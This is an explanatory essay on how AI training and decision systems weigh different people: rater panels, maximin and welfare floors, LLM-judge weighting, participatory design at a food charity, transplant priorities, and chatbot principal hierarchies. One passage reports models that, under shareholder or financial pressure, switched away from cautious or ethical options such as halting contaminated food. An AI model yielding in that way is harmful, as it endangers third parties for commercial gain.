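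The Hard Panel version of the training uses only the panel's comparisons, while the Soft Panel version uses everyone's but weights each rater by her chance of being selected for the panel. Suppose a pool has 80 raters under 45 and 20 over 45, and the panel needs ten of each. A younger rater has a one in eight chance of being selected and an older rater has a one in two chance, so the older rater counts four times as much. This exactly cancels the imbalance in the earlier example. Both versions average each rater's comparisons before combining them with other people's, so supplying more comparisons doesn't give a rater more influence.

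To test the results, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles for AI behaviour drawn from rules that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. The team used GPT-5.2 to help write 40 questions for each principle, then had it rank the answers from differently trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Comparison | How often the first model's answer ranked higher |
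|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's own US sample | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |

The Soft Panel's advantage is small but probably real, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 50.6 to 53.4. It also comes from two changes at once, because the unweighted training didn't equalise the raters' workloads either.

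The Hard Panel's larger advantage is harder to interpret. Averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, the two versions have the same training objective, so matching the population can't be the whole reason one did so much better. The team drew only one panel for its main test, and that panel's members may have supplied unusually useful comparisons. Every model also received the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel's comparisons came up about 20 times each and the full dataset's only twice. The Hard Panel model still ranked first when the team trained it for less time as a check, but training on several different panels would be more convincing.

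Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A woman in Leeds can stand in for an American of the same age, religion and education without sharing the American's views on guns or health care. Nobody has yet asked actual Americans which model's answers they prefer.

Even if the panel perfectly represented US adults, the last step of training would still favour the majority out of proportion to its size. If 60 per cent of adults prefer A, a model that accurately learns their preferences with a β of 0.1 gives A nearly every time.

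### Protecting the worst-off group

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups of raters by training the model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose each of the 60 raters who prefer A gets a satisfaction of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the 40 who prefer B get the reverse. If the model gives A with probability p, the first group's expected satisfaction is p and the second's is 1 − p. The lower of these is highest when p is one half, so under maximin the model should give each answer half the time.

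The sizes of the groups don't matter, so a single dissenter among 100 people would also get her answer half the time, which gives her 99 times the influence of anyone else. This is hard to defend when the dispute is about the tone of an email. But if both groups value a compromise at 0.9, the method chooses it every time. The proportional method would choose it only 29 per cent of the time. Of the 100 raters, 40 prefer the compromise to A, so its limit is 40 per cent, the same as B's, while A's is 60 per cent.

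Someone has to define the groups, and Kim and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally need data on which group each rater belongs to. Someone also has to decide when one group is worse off than another. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would change none of the predictions but might change which group looks worst off.

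Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a zero point, which is how well she would do if the system chose between the two answers by coin toss. They summarise a system by its impact, which is how much more of each feature, such as caution or brevity, its answers contain than answers chosen by coin toss. A person's welfare is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by how much she values the feature. Choosing weights for people therefore means choosing one of the possible distributions of benefit and harm. A designer can also start from the distribution, for example by requiring that nobody do worse than with coin tosses.

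Suppose people ask two kinds of question equally often. The table shows what each person gains or loses if the system always gives the majority's answer instead of choosing by coin toss.

| | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of question | +3 | −1 |
| Second kind of question | +1 | −1.25 |

With equal weights, the system gives the majority's answer to both kinds of question, because the total gains exceed the total losses on each. Each of the 60 people in the majority gains 4 and each of the 40 in the minority loses 2.25, for a net total of 150. If nobody may end up below zero, the best system still gives the majority's answer to the first kind but gives the minority's answer to the second kind 90 per cent of the time. The 60 then gain 2.2 each, the 40 break even, and the total falls to 132.

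Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor like this always gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here each of the 40 has an effective weight of 1.2. Raising the floor as far as possible gives maximin.

They applied this to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers, estimating how much each person valued 15 features. An equally weighted sum, pooled RLHF and a random choice of rater each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors removed the losses below the chosen level, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of that decline came from protecting a small number of people.

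These are calculations from estimated preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 features are enough. A floor for everyone also protects people whose preferences deserve no protection. If someone enjoys answers that insult others, polite answers leave him worse off than a coin toss would, which counts as a harm under the rule.

### When a language model is the judge

Some tasks require one answer for several named people, such as a travel plan for a group of friends. There is no correct plan to check against, so developers often have a language model score the plans during training. The scoring model has to estimate how well a plan suits each traveller and decide how much each traveller counts, often in a single step.

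In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this consistently. They took 60 plans for two to eight travellers and reworded each one 55 times without changing the itinerary or how well it met anyone's requirements. For one weekend trip, Gemini 3 Flash gave a score of 3.5 with the three travellers described in one order and 5.5 with the same travellers in another. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave scores ranging from 3.5 to 8.3 across five different orders.

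To isolate the effect of the weights, the team had Gemini output a weight and a satisfaction score for every traveller. They then measured how much each plan's score changed because the weights differed from their average across the rewordings. The table gives this change as a percentage of the scores' standard deviation, a measure of their spread.

| Travellers | Average movement | 95th percentile |
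|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% |

Drifting weights distort a plan's total score most when the plan suits some travellers much better than others. If two travellers' satisfaction scores are 9 and 4, raising the first one's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering the second's to 0.4 raises the total from 6.5 to 7. If both scores are 6.5, the same change has no effect.

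The drift is real, but with eight travellers it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variance in scores, so most of the instability came from the judge's changing estimates of how satisfied people would be. The figures come from one judge and measure the spread among rewordings of the same plan. They don't directly show how often drift would put a worse plan ahead of a better one, which is what matters in training, because the training method rewards plans that score above the average of their batch.

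Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DecompR, sets the weights before the judge sees any plan. It gives more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to meet, on the theory that they give up more by travelling with the group. The judge then rates the plan separately for each traveller. In the team's example, a traveller with four strict requirements gets a weight of 0.67 and the other two get 0.24 and 0.09. A plan that serves the first traveller badly scores 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights.

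The team used several scoring methods to train a model and tested it on 650 new planning tasks.

| Scoring method in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| No such training | 6.17 | 48.1 |

DecompR was the only method that improved both measures. Two other structured methods, a rubric and a checklist, also left fairness lower than before the training. But the team didn't train a model with separate ratings and equal weights, so it's unclear whether DecompR's gain came from the new weights, from keeping them fixed, or from judging one traveller at a time. Equal weights are fixed too, and in the rewording test they were about as stable as DecompR's.

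Difficulty is also a questionable measure of sacrifice. A traveller may list many requirements and care little about any of them, and the rule gives people a reason to do so. If the traveller with a weight of 0.09 added four strict requirements, her weight would rise to 0.42. So far the team has tested the method only on travel planning.

### Shareholders before training, customers after

A model can also have a default ranking of groups of people. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Each version ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, with one plausible request from each group. Park collected 400 rankings from each version, 50 per decision.

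| Ranked first | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 69% | 28% |
| Customers | 8% | 42% |
| Employees, communities or sustainability | 23% | 30% |

After the extra training, the model favoured a different group, though by a smaller margin. A manager who asked the later version how to cut costs would get advice that tended to put customers first, even if she had never told it to.

The comparison covers one small model, and it can't separate the effect of human feedback from the rest of the extra training. Park deliberately kept the decisions vague, so the rankings show what the model does with little context. A manager who described her company's situation might get a different ranking.

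Park's other experiment suggests that such defaults can be hard to shift. It used 20 choices between two options, such as whether to halt food production when contamination was legal but rising. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. In cases where a model first favoured the more cautious or ethical option, the earlier version of Llama switched in 20 of 30 and the later version in 5 of 57. Of two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

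Some of that resistance is welcome, since few people want a model that recommends selling contaminated food because a rival is doing well. But a company might have a good reason to put its employees ahead of its customers. It is unclear how easily the company could get the model to do so, because Park didn't apply the same pressure to the rankings.

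## Setting the weights of an AI system's stakeholders on purpose

Ordinary training gives people weights that nobody chose. Some designers have instead asked the people affected by a system how much each of them should count. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes software that a food charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipients designed together. The participants also decided how many votes each group would have.

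### A food charity's votes

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue passes on food that shops and canteens can't use in time. When a donation comes in, an employee called a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers could face more than 100 donations on a busy day and tended to pick organisations they had used recently. A fifth of the recipients ended up with 70 per cent of the donations.

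The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so choosing the nearest recipient tends to favour organisations whose clients are better off.

Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants for a process with four steps:

1. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients, which differed in things like travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation.
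2. Software used those choices to build a model of the participant's priorities. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and picked whichever version represented them better. Ten picked the model.
3. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and a weighted Borda count adds up the rankings.
4. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

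All but one participant thought people's weights should depend on their roles. The researchers averaged the participants' proposed weights for the four groups and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Votes out of 100 | Participants | Votes each | Participants' main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 | They run the service and know all of it |
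| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 | They have to accept the food |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 | They deal with both donors and recipients |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 | Their part ends when the food leaves |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share. Fourteen put the donors last or tied for last, and the donors themselves agreed, so self-interest can't explain that judgement. Averaging the proposals gave every participant the same influence over the weights. This is one way to stop the regress of deciding who decides how much each person's vote counts.

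The participants' reasons resemble Mill's. They gave the staff nearly half the votes because the staff knew the whole operation, not because they had the most to lose. The people who eat the food had no votes, although a hungry family has more at stake in where the food goes than a dispatcher does. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Eight employees of the recipient organisations represented them, much as trustees would. One of the eight worked at an animal shelter and had as many votes as the director of a food pantry.

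The groups' power may also differ from their weights. Suppose there are only two possible recipients and each group votes as a bloc. The staff win with the support of any one other group and lose only if the other three unite against them. The Banzhaf index gives the staff half the power and every other group a sixth, so the donors with 11 votes are as powerful as the recipients with 24. The mismatch is probably smaller in practice, because people in the same group disagree and the models rank many recipients at once. But the participants wanted donors to count for less than half as much as recipients, and they may not have got that.

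The researchers tested the finished system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| | Dispatchers' choices | System's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients who got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between recipients, from 0 to 100 on the Gini scale | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

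In simulations, the system spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. But the simulations don't show that the group weights were good ones, because the team compared the system only with the dispatchers and with random choice. Much of the improvement may come from software that keeps track of who has already received food. The weights could still have mattered, because the staff's models put most emphasis on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups gave poverty and food access about as much importance as distance.

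How the researchers asked people for their priorities also made a difference. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote scoring rules, but the model built from her choices favoured short drives, because comparing pairs of recipients made her think about daily operations. She decided that the model was closer to what mattered in practice. Both versions reflected her sincere views, and her choice between them determined how 15 votes were cast, more than the six donors had combined.

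### Averaging priorities for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between the results of whole transplant systems instead of between patients. In one example, the second system adds 0.7 years of life per donated heart and prevents 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but gives 55 fewer transplants a year to people from deprived areas. After about 40 choices like this, an algorithm can estimate how much weight a person puts on each of six goals. The table shows the results for 26 respondents.

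| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from deprived areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short transport distances | 0.04 | 0.04 |

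Respondents disagreed more than the averages show. The weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, this suggests that a few respondents cared a great deal about these patients, while most cared very little.

Averaging also assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong. A person's choices show how much she cares about one goal compared with another, but not how much she cares about transplants overall. The team puts everyone's weights on a common scale, so someone who agonised over every choice counts the same as someone who hardly minded.

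As with other kinds of normalisation, the choice of scale affects the result. Suppose Ada cares only about years of life, while Ben cares equally about all six goals. If each person's weights must add up to 1, years of life get 58 per cent of the total weight in the average. The team's formula instead makes the *squares* of each person's weights add up to 1. Ada's single weight is still 1, but Ben's six weights are now 0.41 each, or 2.45 in total. Years of life then get only 41 per cent, because this scale gives more influence to people who spread their concern over several goals. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging requires a common scale and that they could have combined the preferences in other ways.

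The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The published figures cover their age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any of them needed a heart transplant. They were mostly judging how other people should fare, so they were expressing what Dworkin called external preferences. People with nothing to gain may be fairer judges, but an average of their views doesn't represent the patients.

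The United States offers donor hearts in a strict order of 68 tiers, based on factors such as urgency, blood type and distance. A patient can't overtake someone in a higher tier, however many years she would gain from a transplant. The team designed a policy to serve the respondents' average priorities and simulated it with data from 2019. The policy achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the tier system achieved 66 per cent.

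The comparison gives the new policy an advantage, since the score is based on the respondents' priorities and the tiers were not designed to meet them. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years scored 92 per cent, although it ignores the other five goals. Most of the improvement therefore came from pursuing years of life. The other goals still made a difference to some patients. Under the new policy, 66.2 per cent of those from deprived areas received a transplant, compared with 60.8 per cent under the simple rule.

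### Gabriel's fair principles

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that designers of AI should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. He thought every leading theory has implications that are very hard to accept, and that even someone who found the right theory couldn't persuade everyone else by argument alone. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore impose one group's values on the rest.

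He considered three ways of finding them, and the food charity example can test whether they set weights. The first is to look for values that already have wide support, such as human rights. These might forbid the charity from abandoning a neighbourhood, but they can't determine whether volunteers should have 19 votes or 30. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel suggested that they might give priority to the worst-off, which is a reason to send more food to poor areas but not obviously a reason to give anyone more votes. The third is to combine people's views, for example by voting, but this requires weights to have been set already. Gabriel himself noted that such methods seem unable to settle who has standing or how to measure and combine their views.

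In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that some uses of AI must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, which requires particular attention to the worst-off. "Particular attention" could mean anything from breaking ties in their favour to following maximin.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) presents an account, developed with Geoffrey Keeling, that treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write an eviction letter. The landlord's intentions are clear, but the tenant is also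 owed a justification for how the system treats her. Gabriel and Keeling think AI should follow principles that come from a fair process, and that these principles can vary with context.

The account is about claims, but Gabriel's summary gives no way to measure their strength. It seems to rule out ignoring the tenant, since nobody could justify that to her, but it leaves any more precise weight to the process. A 2024 DeepMind report on AI assistants, which both men helped to write, counts an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party, such as the user or the developer, at another's expense. This is closer to a theory of weights, but people can't tell what is disproportionate without knowing the right proportion.

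### Lotteries in automated decisions

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Gabriel's idea of a fair procedure and uses Broome's theory of claims to argue for randomness in automated decisions, partly because AI operates at a large scale. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson similarly argued in 2024 for randomness when machine learning is used to allocate scarce goods.

Scale could matter when many people use the same system. Suppose ten landlords with one flat each use software that rates Ada's claim at 51 and Ben's at 49. If every landlord goes by the higher rating, Ada gets ten offers and Ben gets none, though the difference may only be an error. If each landlord holds a separate draw that gives Ada a 51 per cent chance and Ben 49 per cent, Ben can expect about five offers, and his chance of getting none is about 0.1 per cent. The draws must be separate, because if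 the software makes one draw for all ten landlords, Ben has a 51 per cent chance of getting no offers.

As with donor hearts, setting the odds requires numbers, not just a ranking, and the scores that software produces often don't measure the strength of people's claims. A landlord's software typically predicts who will pay the rent, but someone with a high salary doesn't have a stronger claim to a home than a family who will otherwise sleep in their car. A lottery based on those predictions would mostly give richer people better chances.

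### Who can give a chatbot instructions

The chatbot makers OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own rules for ranking the parties involved. There are usually four: the AI company, the businesses that build products with its model, the people who use those products, and third parties whom the answers affect. The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in December 2025, with the constitution that Anthropic published for its model, Claude, in January 2026.

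| Party | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Its top rules override everyone else's instructions | Has the most trust, though Claude may refuse seriously unethical requests |
| Business customer | Comes next, within OpenAI's rules | Has roughly the authority of an employer |
| User | Comes next, within the limits the business sets | Has somewhat less trust, but some protections the business can't remove |
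| Third parties | Instructions in websites or documents have no authority by default | Their instructions are only information, but their interests still matter |

These mainly rank authority rather than weigh interests. Suppose an airline tells its chatbot to discuss only flights, and a passenger asks for help with an essay. Under either company's rules, the airline's instruction prevails, even if the passenger wants the help ten times as much as the airline wants to refuse it. A strong enough preference would win in a weighted sum, but the published orders work more like the tiers for heart transplants.

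Having more authority doesn't make a party's interests matter more, just as a manager's power to give a clerk orders doesn't make her life worth more than his. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep authority separate from the weight given to interests. OpenAI's rules forbid its models from adopting OpenAI's revenue as a goal of their own. Anthropic wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight in how it helps people.

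Interests matter more directly in a few situations. If the passenger writes that the man beside him has stopped breathing, Anthropic's rules require Claude to direct him to emergency help, whatever the airline's instructions. When a request could harm third parties, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Claude is then weighing interests, though without numerical weights. The third parties have standing but no authority, which is close to Stilz's view that decision-makers often owe outsiders consideration but not a say.

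Authority can still affect whose interests a system serves. For example, an airline can instruct its chatbot to recommend only the airline's flights. A passenger may then pay more than a rival airline would have charged, even though no rule ranks her interests below the airline's.

### Giving the public control

In 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects that involved people in designing AI and found that most had consulted them only on narrow details. The food charity's participants had much more influence, because they decided how much need and distance should matter and how many votes each group would have. But the charity had already decided to use matching software, and the researchers chose which factors it would use, picking those that people had mentioned most often in an earlier study and that had reliable data.

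AI companies have also consulted the public. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and changed parts of its Model Spec in response, though the company decided which changes to make.

Among social-choice proposals from 2026, Sana and colleagues' representative panel could give the public more control. So could Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, if the public rather than the designers chose how to distribute benefits and harms. The public would still have to decide how much each person counts in that choice.

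Suppose the 60 and the 40 in the earlier example voted on whether to adopt the floor that keeps anyone from doing worse than with coin tosses. With the floor, each of the 60 would lose 1.8 and each of the 40 would gain 2.25. If everyone votes for what benefits them, the floor loses by 60 to 40. It also loses if votes are weighted by stakes, because the majority would lose 108 in total and the minority would gain only 90. Under Farzulla's consent rule, the result could depend on what is already in place. The majority holds about 55 per cent of the stakes, so with a threshold of two thirds, the majority couldn't remove an existing floor and the minority couldn't introduce one. The 40 therefore need other people to care about fairness, or a guarantee that is in place before anyone votes.

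### Should developers keep the decision?

Developers have practical reasons to keep control. The food charity's project took a year, and 8 of the 23 participants completed only the first one or two sessions. A general chatbot faces far more kinds of trade-offs than a food charity. A company must also answer for the harm its product causes, which is harder if it has handed important decisions to the public.

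Lee and colleagues accept that designers can work alone when everyone agrees on the goal, such as reducing driving time. They warn that some participants may hold unacceptable views, and they suggest using principles everyone can accept to limit the public's control. A developer might add that small groups of participants don't necessarily represent the public. It isn't obvious that 26 people from academic communities have more right to set priorities for transplants than the experts who wrote the tiers.

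The charity's participants gave its staff almost half the votes, which suggests that people sometimes want those who run a system to have the most influence. But the participants shared the local charity's aims, and people may be less willing to trust a company that profits from their use of its product.

An AI company has its own interests in these disputes, and people tend to favour the standard that pays them more. Even well-meaning designers can misjudge what others want. The charity's staff assumed volunteers would care most about short drives. When one employee saw that the volunteers' models gave travel time less weight than she had expected, she wondered whether she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Lee and colleagues also mention scheduling software in Boston that was meant to reduce racial disparities in school start times. The designers had overlooked things that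 mattered to the community, people objected, and the city never adopted it.

Competition between AI companies gives the least protection to people who have no authority under the published rules. Dissatisfied businesses and users can often switch to another model, but a tenant can't choose which chatbot her landlord uses to write an eviction letter.

It seems reasonable for developers to decide who can give a system instructions and to set its safety limits, because those decisions need to be consistent and someone has to be responsible for them. Developers have a weaker case for deciding alone how to balance a landlord's interests against a tenant's. The food charity let the affected groups help with that kind of decision, but it had one task and four fairly clear groups. Doing the same for a general chatbot would be much harder, because its user may be a tenant in one conversation and a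 landlord in the next.
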